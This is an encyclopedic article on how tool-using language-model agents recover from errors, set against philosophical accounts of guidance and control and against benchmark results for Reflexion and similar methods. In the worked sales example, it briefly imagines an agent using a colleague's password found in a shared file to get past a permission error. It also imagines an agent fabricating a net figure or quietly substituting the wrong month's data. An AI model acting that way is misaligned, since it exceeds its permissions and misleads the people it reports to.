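# Error recovery and self-correction in tool-using language-model agents as evidence of guidance and control

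## How a tool-using language model meets an error

In research on language-model agents, error recovery is what a system does after an operation fails. It may try the operation again, change its request, take another route to the goal, or tell the user that it cannot continue. Self-correction is a model's revision of its own earlier output or plan. Error recovery can include self-correction, but a model can also revise a plan when nothing has failed, or repeat a failed request without revising anything. Engineers study both because online services time out, change their data formats and refuse access. Both also bear on the philosophy of action, where some philosophers take readiness to adjust when things go wrong as a mark of guidance, meaning that an agent is in charge of what it does.

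A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On its own, it cannot open a file or look up today's sales. To do these things, it needs tools, which are outside programs it can call by writing a request in an agreed format. Engineers call a model that runs in a loop with tools an agent. The label leaves open whether the system is an agent in the philosophical sense.

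### The agent loop

A model with tools still produces only text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". It writes a tool call, a structured request for outside software to do something such as read a file or query a database. The harness does the rest: this is the ordinary software around the model that runs the tool calls, returns the results and determines when to stop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The cycle there, and in outline in other agents, goes like this:

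1. The harness puts together the context, the text that the model will read. At the start it holds standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request.
2. The model reads the context and writes either a tool call or a message to the user.
3. If the model has written a tool call, the harness runs it.
4. The harness adds the call and its result to the end of the context.
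5. The model reads the whole context, now longer, and writes its next step.

The last three steps repeat until the model writes a message with no tool call. A harness can also end the run, for instance when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a format in which each call contains an identifier, a tool name and arguments. A weather request, for example, might name the tool `get_weather` and give San Francisco as the location. The result has the same identifier, some content, such as "15 degrees", and an error flag if the tool failed. The model never receives the tool's code. Whether the weather service has crashed or is returning yesterday's readings, the model receives only a few words of text, and only the crash is likely to be flagged as an error.

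Each piece of the context also has a role label, which shows where it comes from. Bolin lists four for OpenAI's interface, from most to least weight: system, developer, user and assistant (the model itself). Many formats label tool results "tool", while Anthropic's interface sends them back inside a message labelled "user", so the same error text can reach two models under different labels.

### Where a failure leaves its trace

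Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it continues a text, and they do not change during a run. If a model meets an error at its third step, the same model takes the fourth step with a longer text as input. Bolin explains that each request to the model in Codex is stateless, so the harness sends the entire history every time, including the model's earlier reasoning in encrypted form. The server may reuse computation from the unchanged part of the text, which saves time but adds no information.

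A failure can affect later steps in only two ways. A record of it can remain in the context, where the model reads it, or it can change what the harness does. For example, the harness may end the run after five failures. The outside world may have changed too, as when a crashed program leaves a half-written file, but that change reaches the model only when a later tool result brings it into the context.

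The context route is less dependable than it looks, because the harness can edit the context. Every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once, so when a conversation grows past a set threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step engineers call compaction. The record of an early error may not survive this step, which may be why an agent repeats an old mistake after compaction.

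Some errors never enter the model's context. Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared format for exchanging calls and results. Its current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), separates protocol errors, such as a call to a tool that does not exist, from tool execution errors, such as a date in the wrong format. It states that the harness should pass execution errors to the model so that the model can correct itself. The harness may also pass on protocol errors, though the specification considers recovery from these less likely. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, the guide for programmers, states without qualification that the model never sees a protocol error.

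The Model Context Protocol used to draw the line between protocol errors and tool execution errors differently. *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, the proposal that changed this, describes a flight-booking tool that rejects past departure dates. Under the older wording, a server could return that rejection as a protocol error. The code editor Cursor would then typically send a date in 2024, fail, and send the same call again, three times over. The model had no sign of what was wrong with the date, so although the repetition looks like obstinacy in a log, it is weak evidence of what the model would have done with that information.

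When the message does reach the model, its wording matters a great deal. In an example from the programmers' guide, a tool for reading notes is called with the name "drafts". It returns a message that no such note exists, followed by a list of existing notes, which contains only "welcome". The model's next call asks for "welcome". This is a real correction, but the model could make it mainly because whoever wrote the error message included the list.

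### What each failure calls for

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) uses the term "decision step" for the point at which the model first reads a failed result. The model can then repeat the call, call the same tool with different arguments, call a different tool, or answer in text. Woo and colleagues sort errors by which action would be correct. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) classifies failures in ToolMaze, a set of test tasks with deliberately broken tools, by whether the failure is explicit and whether it goes away on a retry. The tasks also vary in whether they can be completed another way. Combining the two schemes gives five cases.

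| Failure | Example | Response it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | An overloaded server turns a request away | Repeat the same call |
| Fixable | An editing tool rejects a call because the text to replace is empty | Change the arguments |
| Permanent, with an alternative | One price service has shut down, and another offers the same prices | Switch tools |
| Permanent, without an alternative | A service demands a permission that the agent lacks | Stop and report |
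| Silent | An inventory tool returns a stock count of minus four | Notice that something is wrong |

A silent failure is a tool failure that returns plausible but wrong or incomplete data with no warning. All the other failures in the table are explicit, usually signalled by an error code. Automatic checks on the form of a result help only a little with silent failures. They catch a missing field, or a word where a number should be, but they accept a stock count of minus four because it is a valid number. Catching that error requires knowing that shops do not hold negative stock. An agent that notices the bad figure must still find the right response to the fault behind it, which may be transient or permanent.

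Real errors do not always fit one row. Woo and colleagues keep a separate category for ambiguous errors, such as a missing file, which might call for another path, another command or a report to the user. A timeout can leave the agent unsure whether the action happened. If a payment request times out, the payment may still have gone through, and a second attempt may pay twice. Retrying after a transient failure is right only when repeating the action does no harm, or when the agent has first checked that the original attempt did not take effect.

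### A worked example

Suppose a shop manager asks an agent for March sales, net of refunds. The agent has one tool that fetches sales and another that fetches refunds. Both tools send requests to the company's server over HTTP, the protocol of the web, and the server answers each request with a numerical status code.

The model reads the manager's request and writes a call to the sales tool for March. The harness sends the call, and the server returns a 503 code. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding et al., 2022), the internet standard that defines these codes, reserves 503 for a server that temporarily cannot handle a request because of overload or maintenance and will probably recover after some delay. The harness adds the code and its short message to the context. The model now reads the manager's request, its own call and the error, and writes the same call again. This time the server returns a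 total of £38,250.

The model next calls the refunds tool for March. The server returns the code 403 with a message that reading refunds requires the "finance" role. A 403 means that the server understood the request but refuses it. The standard advises against automatically repeating the request with the same credentials, and MDN's *403 Forbidden*, a reference page for web developers, warns that an unchanged request will fail in the same way. The model writes to the manager that sales for March came to £38,250, that the account has no permission to read refunds, and that the net figure must wait until somebody with the finance role supplies the refund data. The message contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

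Both errors arrived in the same place, as a code and a line of text. The model correctly repeated its call after one and stopped after the other. But the standard allows a client to retry after a 403 with different credentials, and an agent that found a colleague's password in a shared file could use it to fetch the refunds. A test that checked only the net figure would count this as a recovery, although nobody had given the agent permission to use the password.

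### What "recovery" can mean

Writers on the subject use "recovery" for at least four different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the rest.

Repeating a call requires the least of a system. A program that ignores the content of every error and calls again will eventually get past most transient failures, but it will also repeat a call that cannot succeed until the harness stops it. Repairing a call requires more, because something in the error has to shape the new arguments, as when a system tries a later date after its first is rejected. Repair is much easier when the system can copy the correct value from the error than when it has to work out what went wrong from a bare code.

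When an agent replans, it keeps its goal but tries another way to reach it. For example, if the manager's company had also published a monthly summary of refunds that the agent was free to read, the agent could have replanned by turning to that summary. This requires some understanding of what the failed call was for, because only that purpose makes the summary a substitute.

Reporting honestly differs from the other responses because the task may remain undone. The final message should state accurately which calls succeeded, which failed, and what is still unknown. The corresponding fault is fabrication, which means asserting as fact a result that the agent never obtained or that its data do not support. If the model had subtracted a plausible guess for refunds and given the manager a net figure, the answer would have seemed more helpful but been worse. An honest report of an unfinished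 task earns no credit under a measure of finished tasks, so Zhu and colleagues score recovery separately from task success and count giving up on an unsolvable task as a recovery.

### What could have produced the sequence

In the manager's case, an outside observer sees a log with a 503 error, a repeated call, a result, a 403 error and a report. One explanation is control, meaning that the system was steering towards the net sales figure, treated each error as relevant to that goal, and would have acted differently if the errors or the goal had been different.

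A learned habit could also explain this behaviour. Training data contain many failed requests and people's responses to them, from which a model could learn to retry a call after a 503 error and apologise after a 403. Anthropic's documentation describes similar regularities. According to Anthropic, when a call is invalid or lacks a required argument, Claude retries two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user. Anthropic's guide to tool use also says that Claude recovers from errors more gracefully with certain tools whose exact format appeared in its training than with custom tools that do the same job. A habit tied to familiar formats would produce this difference, but the difference is weak evidence against control, because a skilled human driver also drives better in a familiar car.

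The harness may also have handled both errors with little involvement from the model. A few lines of code could repeat any request that fails with a 503 and pass on only the eventual result, so the first error would never enter the model's context and the model would have nothing to recover from. A few more lines could end the run at a 403 and print a stock message about permissions. The manager would receive the same figure and much the same explanation. Since control, habit and a rule in the harness can all produce this sequence, we need further evidence to tell which of them did.

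## What philosophers require of guidance and control

The manager's log is about equally consistent with control, learned habit and a rule in the harness, and choosing between these explanations requires some idea of what control is. Philosophers of action have worked for decades on the closely related question of what distinguishes something a person does, such as raising an arm, from something that merely happens to the person, such as a doctor lifting the arm.

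According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard theory holds that an action is intentional because the agent's mental states and events cause it. Donald Davidson gave this theory its classic form in 1963 (Di Nucci, *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, 2013). On his view, a person flips a switch intentionally only if the right pair of mental states causes the movement, such as a desire to light the room and a belief that flipping the switch will do so.

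Davidson also raised the best-known difficulty. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slacken and he loses the rope. His desire and belief caused the movement they gave him reason to make, yet he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, in which the right mental states cause the right result in the wrong way.

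### Guidance while the movement unfolds

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that a movement is an action if the person guides it as it occurs. He concluded that causal theorists were wrong to focus on the movement's earlier causes, which do not settle whether the person is guiding it. Aguilar (2020), in *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance*, adds that the causes Davidson focuses on may be over before the action starts, whereas a person who is acting guides the movement for as long as it lasts. Aguilar allows one exception, for "ballistic" actions that are too fast to correct once begun.

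A single tool call resembles a ballistic action, because the model cannot alter the call after the harness has sent it. If a language-model agent guides anything, it must guide the longer course of a task, where it can change direction after each new result.

Frankfurt begins with purposive behaviour, a broader category than action. Behaviour is purposive when adjustments compensate for forces that would otherwise throw it off course. Frankfurt adds that the adjustments must have a different explanation from the state of affairs that prompted them, so there has to be an independent mechanism ready to make corrections. A stream that flows round a boulder does not compensate in this sense, because the boulder and the slope explain both the obstruction and the new course.

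Guidance by such a mechanism may still not be guidance by the person. For example, a person's pupils widen when the light fades to let more of it in. This is purposive, but a local process in the body produces it, and the person does not guide it. Frankfurt therefore sets two problems: to explain what guided behaviour is, and to specify when the guidance belongs to the agent.

An agent can guide its behaviour without ever correcting it. Frankfurt describes a driver who is satisfied with the speed and direction of a car coasting downhill and never intervenes. The driver still guides the car's movement, because the driver is prepared to intervene if necessary and is in a position to do so "more or less effectively". A sleeping driver's car might happen to follow the same path, but the sleeping driver would not have been ready to respond if a child had stepped out. A run in which nothing goes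 wrong is therefore weak evidence of guidance, whether by a driver or by a tool-using agent. Researchers have to disturb the run, preferably in several ways, to find out whether anything is ready to correct it.

Guidance also does not require human sophistication. Frankfurt compares a spider walking with a spider whose legs a boy moves in the same pattern using strings. The walking spider directly controls its movements, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also observes. Frankfurt thinks the same contrast exists in people, so an account of action cannot rest on faculties that spiders lack. Aguilar describes the resulting picture as a gradual scale from a spider spinning its web to a person casting a vote.

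Explaining the manager's log as "learned habit" does not rule out guidance, because a response can be both habitual and guided if it adjusts to what gets in the way. Nobody supposes that the spider reasoned its way to its gait, and a tennis player's best shots come from years of practice, yet both the gait and the shots are guided. Habit is an alternative to control only where it is rigid, as when the same apology follows every error.

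"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, described this kind of compensation much earlier, using negative feedback to explain purpose in both machines and animals. The gap between a system's present state and its goal steers its next movement, as in a target-seeking torpedo. They distinguished this from a snake's strike at a frog, which has a goal but ends too quickly for the snake to correct it. Frankfurt also mentions negative feedback, and points out that the mechanisms ready to correct a bodily movement may never receive the feedback that would trigger them. But the 1943 account does not address the problem of the pupil. An agent loop returns errors to the model much as a torpedo's sensors return them to its rudder, and whose guidance this is, if anyone's, remains an open question.

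John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza use the similar phrase "guidance control" differently, to name a condition people must meet to be morally responsible for what they do. Whether a language model guided a bad recovery is a separate question from whether anyone could fairly blame the model for it.

### Whether guidance needs mental causes

Alfred Mele, who defends the causal approach, thinks it can account for Frankfurt's coasting driver. The driver is satisfied with the car's speed, which requires some desire or intention about it. Mele sees no reason why that desire or intention can't be among the causes of the coasting.

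Di Nucci replies that Mele has shown only that we may attribute an intention to coast to the driver, whereas a causal theory needs that intention to be necessary. He argues that the behaviour makes sense without it. Perhaps the driver intends only to get home, lets the car coast because that does not interfere with getting home, and would brake if something threatened the journey.

Causal theorists have also tried to exclude deviant cases by writing more detail into the agent's plan, but Di Nucci argues that each added detail allows a new deviant case. For example, a gunman's shot might miss but wake a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim. The theorist can say that the plan was to kill with a bullet to the chest. But the bullet could then strike a protective vest and knock the victim onto a knife.

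In the last version of Di Nucci's example, Ian's bullet travels exactly as he planned, but only because an invisible superhero steers it to the target in mid-flight. Ian still does not control the shot. A harness that silently repairs a model's faulty call would play the same role as the superhero.

Di Nucci accepts that people have intentions and that these may play some causal role in action, and does not offer a complete rival theory. The driver still intends to get home, since without some goal an intervention would have no purpose. But if Di Nucci's argument is right, an observer can investigate guidance by studying an agent's readiness to correct its behaviour, before settling which mental states caused that behaviour. This helps with language models, because philosophers disagree about whether these models have beliefs and desires.

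### Shepherd's measure of control

Frankfurt's phrase "more or less effectively" leaves open how effective the driver has to be. Joshua Shepherd's theory makes this a matter of degree. *The contours of control* (Shepherd 2013) measures control mainly by how well behaviour serves an intention. *The Shape of Agency* (Shepherd 2021) extends the account to a wider class of mental states called plan-states.

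A plan-state has to meet three conditions. It represents something as to be done, and so sets a goal. It moves the agent towards that goal, at least partly because its content lays out a way to reach it. And it belongs to the agent as a whole, unlike, for example, the states of the early visual system. A plan-state doesn't have to take the form of a sentence, since mental images and map-like representations might also meet these conditions.

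Shepherd describes what such a state contains with a formula from the philosopher Myles Brand, in which a plan is an ordered triple ⟨A, h, g⟩. A is a set of types of behaviour, h is a function that orders them by how they depend on one another, and g picks out the results that are the goals. For the sales agent, A would contain fetching the sales, fetching the refunds and subtracting, h would place the subtraction after both fetches, and g would pick out the net figure for March.

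The third element matters because two agents can differ in it while sharing the first two. Brand imagines two people who follow the same cake recipe, one to get a cake and the other to test the recipe. A technician checking whether the refunds tool enforces its permissions might make the same calls as the sales agent, but would count a 403 as a success. We can't tell from a log of calls and errors which responses were corrections unless we know the goal.

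Shepherd defines the control an agent possesses as a rate of success. Take a set of circumstances C in which the agent has the plan and the plan helps to cause the behaviour. Choose a level L of match between the behaviour and the plan. Then:

control at level L across C = (number of circumstances in C where the behaviour reaches L or better) ÷ (number of circumstances in C)

Shepherd's example is a darts player called Bill, who aims at the bullseye in 100 circumstances. He hits it 11 times, lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times. For the same throws, his control is therefore 0.11 if the standard is hitting the bullseye, 0.46 if it is landing within an inch and 0.82 if it is landing within five inches.

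A lucky success counts for very little on this measure. Frankie, a hopeless baseball player, shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run, swings hard and hits one. His intention caused a result that matched it perfectly. But he would almost always miss if the ball arrived one mile an hour faster or an inch lower, or if his muscles were slightly more tired. Frankie lacks what Shepherd calls flexible repeatability, the capacity to carry out a plan repeatedly even when circumstances interfere.

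### Possessing control and exercising it

Control, as Shepherd defines it, is something an agent can have without using it on a given occasion. An agent exercises control on a particular occasion when four things are true:

1. The behaviour matches the plan, or some part of it, to a certain degree.
2. That degree of match is within the agent's normal range for circumstances of this type.
3. The behaviour comes about by a causal route that leads to such a match often enough when the agent takes it.
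4. The plan is among the causes of the behaviour.

Shepherd also uses these conditions to solve the problem of deviant causal chains. A good golfer may possess a great deal of control over where the ball lands. Suppose one drive hits a tree and bounces into the middle of the fairway, where the golfer planned to put it. Balls that hit trees usually end up in the rough, so this success was not an exercise of the golfer's control.

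Failure can involve control too. Shepherd considers a basketball player who makes half of his free throws. One shot hits the rim and misses. Since this is a normal result of his usual technique, he exercised some control in getting the ball that close. Similarly, an agent that runs out of permitted ways to finish a task may have controlled much of what it did.

Very low success rates make the theory harder to apply. Suppose an agent succeeds 4 per cent of the time, and its successes and failures come about in exactly the same way. Shepherd argues that the successes are not deviant, because that way of succeeding is normal for the agent, although each success owes something to luck. The agent has done what it can to put itself in a position to succeed. To judge a single recovery by a language-model agent, then, we would need to know how the system usually behaves and how this particular result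 came about, and we can't learn either from the log of one run.

### Choosing the circumstances

This measure depends entirely on the set of circumstances chosen. Frankie's control is 0.5 if the set contains one home run and one miss. Shepherd therefore requires the set to be well selected. It must be large enough that adding cases does not substantially change the result, and whoever chooses it must specify what stays fixed and what varies. Beyond that, the choice depends partly on what the investigator wants to know.

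Shepherd's earlier article distinguishes narrow control from wide control. Narrow control is an agent's success rate when everything outside the agent stays the same and only its own condition varies, including its attention and tiredness. Wide control is the success rate when the surroundings vary as well. An amateur may play darts well in a familiar pub with familiar darts but badly elsewhere, while a professional plays well almost anywhere. Engineers who run the same task many times and compute pass^k, the probability that k separate runs all succeed, measure something closer to narrow control than to wide control.

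An agent's success rate can differ between two well-selected sets. Shepherd imagines an agent with success rates of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.26 across three sets, and declines to merge them into one true figure. The average would hide the reason for the differences. Shepherd compares control to a histogram with many dimensions more than to a single number. A benchmark score is therefore informative about control only when it comes with a description of the tasks and faults used in the test.

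Carlotta Pavese has criticised the theory on this point and several others. The easiest fault to fix is in the wording. Shepherd first defines control so that an agent has it only if the set is well selected, which seems to imply that a theorist could deprive an agent of control by choosing the set badly. Pavese proposes saying instead that an agent has a certain degree of control relative to a well-selected set. This fits Shepherd's own view that there are many such sets.

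Pavese also raises a more serious objection, in which Alvin buys a ticket in his father-in-law's lottery to avoid giving offence but does not want the prize. He plans to lose by buying a ticket that will almost certainly lose. His plan helps to cause what he does and succeeds across nearly every variation of the circumstances, so by Shepherd's measure he controls his loss. But the result of a fair lottery is surely outside a person's control.

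Shepherd accepts that success can be non-deviant even when a random movement produces it, because sometimes success is simply easy. His example in *The Shape of Agency* is an angel that intends to fall and is balanced so precariously on the head of a pin that any movement will make it fall. Sarah Paul raised a worry about similar cases in a discussion of the book (Frost, Paul and Shepherd 2021, *APA Author meets critics for Joshua Shepherd, The Shape of Agency*). She asked whether a nervous spill becomes a controlled one if nearly any tremor will spill a martini. Shepherd replied that in ordinary versions of the story we imagine a more controlled way of spilling the drink and compare the tremor with that. Where the plan specifies no particular way and every way works, nothing makes one spill more controlled than another.

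That reply is consistent, but Alvin's case is still odd, because he would have lost just as often had he wanted to win. John Bishop's rival definition of control, which Shepherd discusses but does not adopt, requires that the agent's behaviour would have differed to match a wide enough range of different intentions. The match required cannot be too exact. In Scott Sehon's example, a pitcher can intentionally move an arm at 70 miles an hour even if the speed would have been the same had the pitcher aimed for 69 or 71.

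When a server is overloaded, an agent faces something like Alvin's lottery, because it will nearly always succeed if it just repeats its call. Shepherd could call this an undemanding kind of control. But a high success rate on such errors hardly helps us distinguish guidance from blind repetition, and we learn more from errors that repetition cannot fix.

Pavese also sees a regress in Shepherd's account. Planning seems to be something we do, so it should require control. Control requires a plan, which would require more planning, and so on. Shepherd could avoid this by allowing that some plan-states arise without any act of planning, which seems plausible for a spider. But Pavese thinks a theory of the difference between actions and mere happenings should not have to deny that planning is an action.

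Pavese holds that control requires knowledge. This gives the expected answer about Alvin, who cannot know that his ticket will lose. It is also meant to explain how skilled people cope with new situations. In experiments with unfamiliar tools, people who can use a screwdriver may turn a screw with a coin, and leading theories attribute this to their knowledge of how tools work. A success rate can record that ability without explaining it. Kim Frost made a related point in the discussion with Paul: a distribution of success rates measures control but does not identify what produces the successes. Shepherd's book describes control itself as whatever package of causal properties is sufficient to produce those rates, and does not claim that the rates identify those properties.

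Frost also doubted that intentional action always requires much control. A basketball player leaps with his back to the basket, flips the ball up wildly, and scores. He could rarely repeat the shot, but he meant to score and threw towards the basket because he knew where it was. Shepherd answered that the player did not score intentionally because he had so little control over that result, though other descriptions of what he did may pick out intentional actions. The choice of description also matters for agents, because a model may have good control over the form of its requests and almost none over whether the task succeeds.

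### Coherence between actions

A system could respond well to every error and still make no progress. Suppose an agent is repairing a program that must pass two tests. It changes a date format to make the first test pass, but the second then fails. It changes the format back to make the second pass, and the first fails again. Each edit is a sensible response to the latest error message, but the second edit undoes the first.

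Nicholas Shea argues that theories of artificial agency have largely overlooked this danger. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, an April 2026 summary of the argument, Shea uses "coherence" loosely for the requirement that an agent should not act in a way that undermines itself. Shea's human example is a guest at a buffet who wants both food and status among friends. The guest has to weigh these goals in a fairly stable way, because a guest who sacrifices status for food at one moment and food for status the next may end up with little of either.

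Whether coherence must be stated as a separate requirement depends on one's account of goals. Some philosophers attribute goals to a system based on patterns in its behaviour. Their accounts already require coherence, because behaviour that kept undoing itself would not show the pattern. Others hold that a system has goals only if it has real internal representations of them. Shea argues that such representations could exist, and guide each step skilfully, without being coordinated with one another, so these accounts must add coherence as a further dimension of agency.

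The need for coherence also grows with ability, because a system with more complex ways of choosing its actions can undermine its own goals in more ways. Shea requires only mechanisms that produce some unity of purpose, since even people are often incoherent. This requirement fills a gap in the other accounts, because Frankfurt's adjustments and Shepherd's success rates are easiest to apply to one goal at a time, while a long task contains many subgoals that can conflict.

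### Five questions for the evidence

None of these philosophers offers a test for tool-using language models, so the five questions below are an interpretation of their accounts, and some of them might reject it. Because control comes in degrees, a system can do well on one question and badly on another.

1. Does the response fit the particular error? Frankfurt's adjustments compensate for a specific disturbance, as a driver steers left when the car drifts right. A system that repeats every failed call is not compensating in this way, even when repetition happens to work. The natural experiment is to keep the task the same and change the error. Alvin's lottery suggests a second experiment, which is to keep the error the same and change the goal.

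2. Does the system find other means when one fails? This comes from Shepherd's idea of flexibility and from the structure of plans, in which a step matters for what depends on it. Shea's requirement belongs here as well. A substitute has to serve the original goal without undoing what earlier steps achieved, so an agent that cannot read March refunds and quietly uses February's has not found another means.

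3. Does success repeat? One recovery may be Frankie's home run. The answer should be a rate, stated together with the circumstances that produced it, and it should include variations in the task and the tools as well as repeated runs under the same conditions.

4. Does the system notice a deviation that nothing announces? A driver gets no error code when the car starts to drift. To be in a position to intervene, the driver has to watch the road and compare what is happening with where the car should be going. An agent that reacts only to explicit failures depends on someone else to do this watching. Silent failures are therefore a harder test of guidance than error messages, though people miss silent errors too, and an occasional lapse does not show that guidance is absent.

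5. Is the system itself the source of the adjustment? The widening pupil and the steered bullet both involve well-directed correction that does not come from the person concerned. Shepherd's third condition on plan-states has the same purpose, but Paul objected that Shepherd explains little about what makes a state belong to the agent, and Shepherd admits to relying on an intuitive understanding of it. Intuition gives less help with a language model in a harness, where even the boundary of the system is open to dispute. If the harness repeats a failed call, the model alone has not recovered, but someone who counts the model and harness together as the agent may say that the agent has.

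## Agents that write down what went wrong and try again

In 2022 and 2023, researchers built several systems in which a language model writes about its progress or its mistakes before it acts again. Many of these researchers call the written diagnosis a reflection. Control requires, in part, finding other means when one fails, and a system that diagnoses a failure and then succeeds another way seems to do this. But something outside the model may have detected the failure, and the second attempt might have succeeded without any diagnosis.

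### Thinking between actions

The simplest of these designs, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), lets the model write "thoughts" as well as call tools. A thought is text that isn't sent to any tool and changes only the context. The model may use one to break the goal into parts, track progress, or propose a new search after one finds nothing. It learns this pattern from a few worked examples in its prompt.

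Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, where a typical task is to find a mug and examine it under a desk lamp. With the best of six prompts, ReAct completed 71% of 134 games. The figure was 45% for the best prompt without thoughts and 37% for BUTLER, an earlier system that had learned from 100,000 expert demonstrations of each type of task. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that the thoughts caused this gain. It attributes the gain to the close similarity between the worked examples and the test tasks, and reports that small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could lower performance.

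ReAct's failure signal is whatever the environment sends back, such as an empty search result or the words "Nothing happens". The model had to work out what this meant for its plan, and it often failed. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of wrong answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. They traced 47% of the failures to faulty reasoning, including a frequent pattern of repeating the same thoughts and actions.

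### Lessons that survive a reset

Reflexion, which Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Reflexion*, works on whole attempts:

1. An actor, often a ReAct agent, attempts the task.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt. The score may be no more than "success" or "fail".
3. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the record of it and writes a short lesson.
4. The harness stores the lesson, usually keeping only the latest one to three, and resets the environment.
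5. The actor tries again with the stored lessons in its context.

The cycle repeats until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the system reaches a limit. The weights are fixed, so any learning has to come from the stored lessons.

The evaluator differed from task to task, and so did the results.

| Task | What signalled failure | Without reflection | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld household games | A hand-written rule | About 75% | 97% (130 of 134) |
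| HotpotQA questions, with GPT-4 | Comparison with the correct answer | 39% | 51% |
| HumanEval programming in Python | Tests that the model wrote | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| MBPP programming in Python | Tests that the model wrote | 80.1% | 77.1% |

In ALFWorld, a rule of a few lines of code detected when the agent was stuck. It ended an attempt if the agent repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or if it took more than 30 actions. In HotpotQA, the evaluator had the right answer, which a deployed agent would rarely have. The model provided its own means of detecting errors only in the programming tasks, where it wrote up to six tests for each program.

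More recent versions divide the work similarly. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) uses Reflexion as a baseline on physics puzzles. In this baseline, the harness detects a failure, prompts a separate copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a reflection, and inserts the reflection into the next attempt's instructions. To save space, the harness cuts each long observation to its first and last 300 characters, so the detail that would explain the failure may never reach the model.

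### Criticising a draft

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the same model writes a draft, criticises it, and rewrites it with all the earlier drafts and criticisms in its context, without an outside evaluator. This repeats for up to four rounds, stopping early if the criticism indicates that no more changes are needed.

The gains were largest where quality was a matter of preference. Evaluators preferred GPT-4's refined dialogue responses to its original ones in 74.6% of cases. On school mathematics problems, however, GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues explain that the models could not detect whether a solution contained an error. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems. The gain rose to more than five percentage points when an outside source indicated which answers were wrong. Other work has also found that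 self-checking often fails without outside help.

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) adds outside evidence to the same cycle. After writing an answer, the model queries a search engine or runs code in an interpreter, writes a critique based on the results, and revises the answer if the critique finds a fault. In a test on 500 factual questions from AmbigNQ, ChatGPT's original answers exactly matched the reference answers 51.8% of the time. Revision without the search engine raised this to 55.2%, and revision with it to 62.0%.

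Gou and colleagues also ran a version that revised only the answers already known to be wrong, which raised the score from 62.0% to 69.6%. The gain came from reliable information about which answers to change, not from better search or writing. Detecting errors was thus a substantial part of the problem, even for a model with a search engine.

### Whether the lesson or the extra attempt did the work

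Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of succeeding on each attempt at a task. If it makes five independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, even though the agent learns nothing between attempts. A fair test of reflection therefore has to compare it with plain retrying and give both systems the same means of detecting failure.

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) ran this comparison on HumanEval. Its baseline called GPT-4 up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time and no written lessons, and stopped when a program passed the example tests supplied with the problem. The baseline's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the best published agent design, and Reflexion cost over 50% more to run than the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that whether reflection helps with programming was still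 an open question, and said it might help on harder tasks.

Shinn and colleagues had some evidence that the written lesson helped. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% with a single attempt. Retrying with test results but no written lesson also gave 60%, lessons without tests gave 52%, and the two together gave 68%. The score fell to 52% because, without tests, the model could not tell when its program was already correct and went on to damage it. But each eight-point difference is only four problems.

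*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared Reflexion with plain retrying on a larger scale. Three models had up to six attempts at each task in two environments, a set of small web-page tasks and a simulated shop called WebShop. Both methods started from the same failed first attempt. Reflexion beat plain retrying in four of the six combinations of model and environment. Its best result was on WebShop with GPT-5.4 nano, where success rose from 39% to 55%, although Shinn and colleagues had found no significant gain on WebShop in 2023. With GLM-4.7-FlashX, Reflexion did slightly worse than retrying in both environments. Both methods had the same number of attempts, but Reflexion used extra computation to write its lessons.

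Bai and colleagues also varied how often the agent saw its lessons. On ALFWorld with GPT-4o-mini, the agent's success rate after six attempts was 76.1% when it always saw them and 74.6% when it never did. Randomly withholding them before about a quarter of the later attempts worked best, at 81.3%. The agent that always saw its lessons solved 15 games that plain retrying missed, but failed 13 that plain retrying solved. Evidently, a lesson can commit an agent to a wrong explanation of its failure, while an agent with no memory of the failure finds a better route by chance.

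Current agents get clearer benefits when the feedback is precise. In *DecompGym*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to write programs for large planning problems, such as cutting stock material with little waste, using a prescribed mathematical method. Each program had to run, come within 1% of the best possible result, and pass an audit in which another model read the code to check that it followed the method. Two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, passed on every first attempt, so they had no failures to correct. Across all twelve models, 119 of 972 first attempts failed.

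For each failure, Cheng and colleagues compared a fresh start with a retry in which the same model first diagnosed the failure and wrote advice. One retry with advice fixed 94 of the 119 failures, and one fresh start fixed 67. After ten attempts, the totals were 117 with advice and 110 with fresh starts, so the advice mostly reduced the number of attempts needed. The next retry with advice succeeded in 41 of 44 cases when the audit had identified the defect, but in only 25 of 64 when the feedback was just that the result had missed its target.

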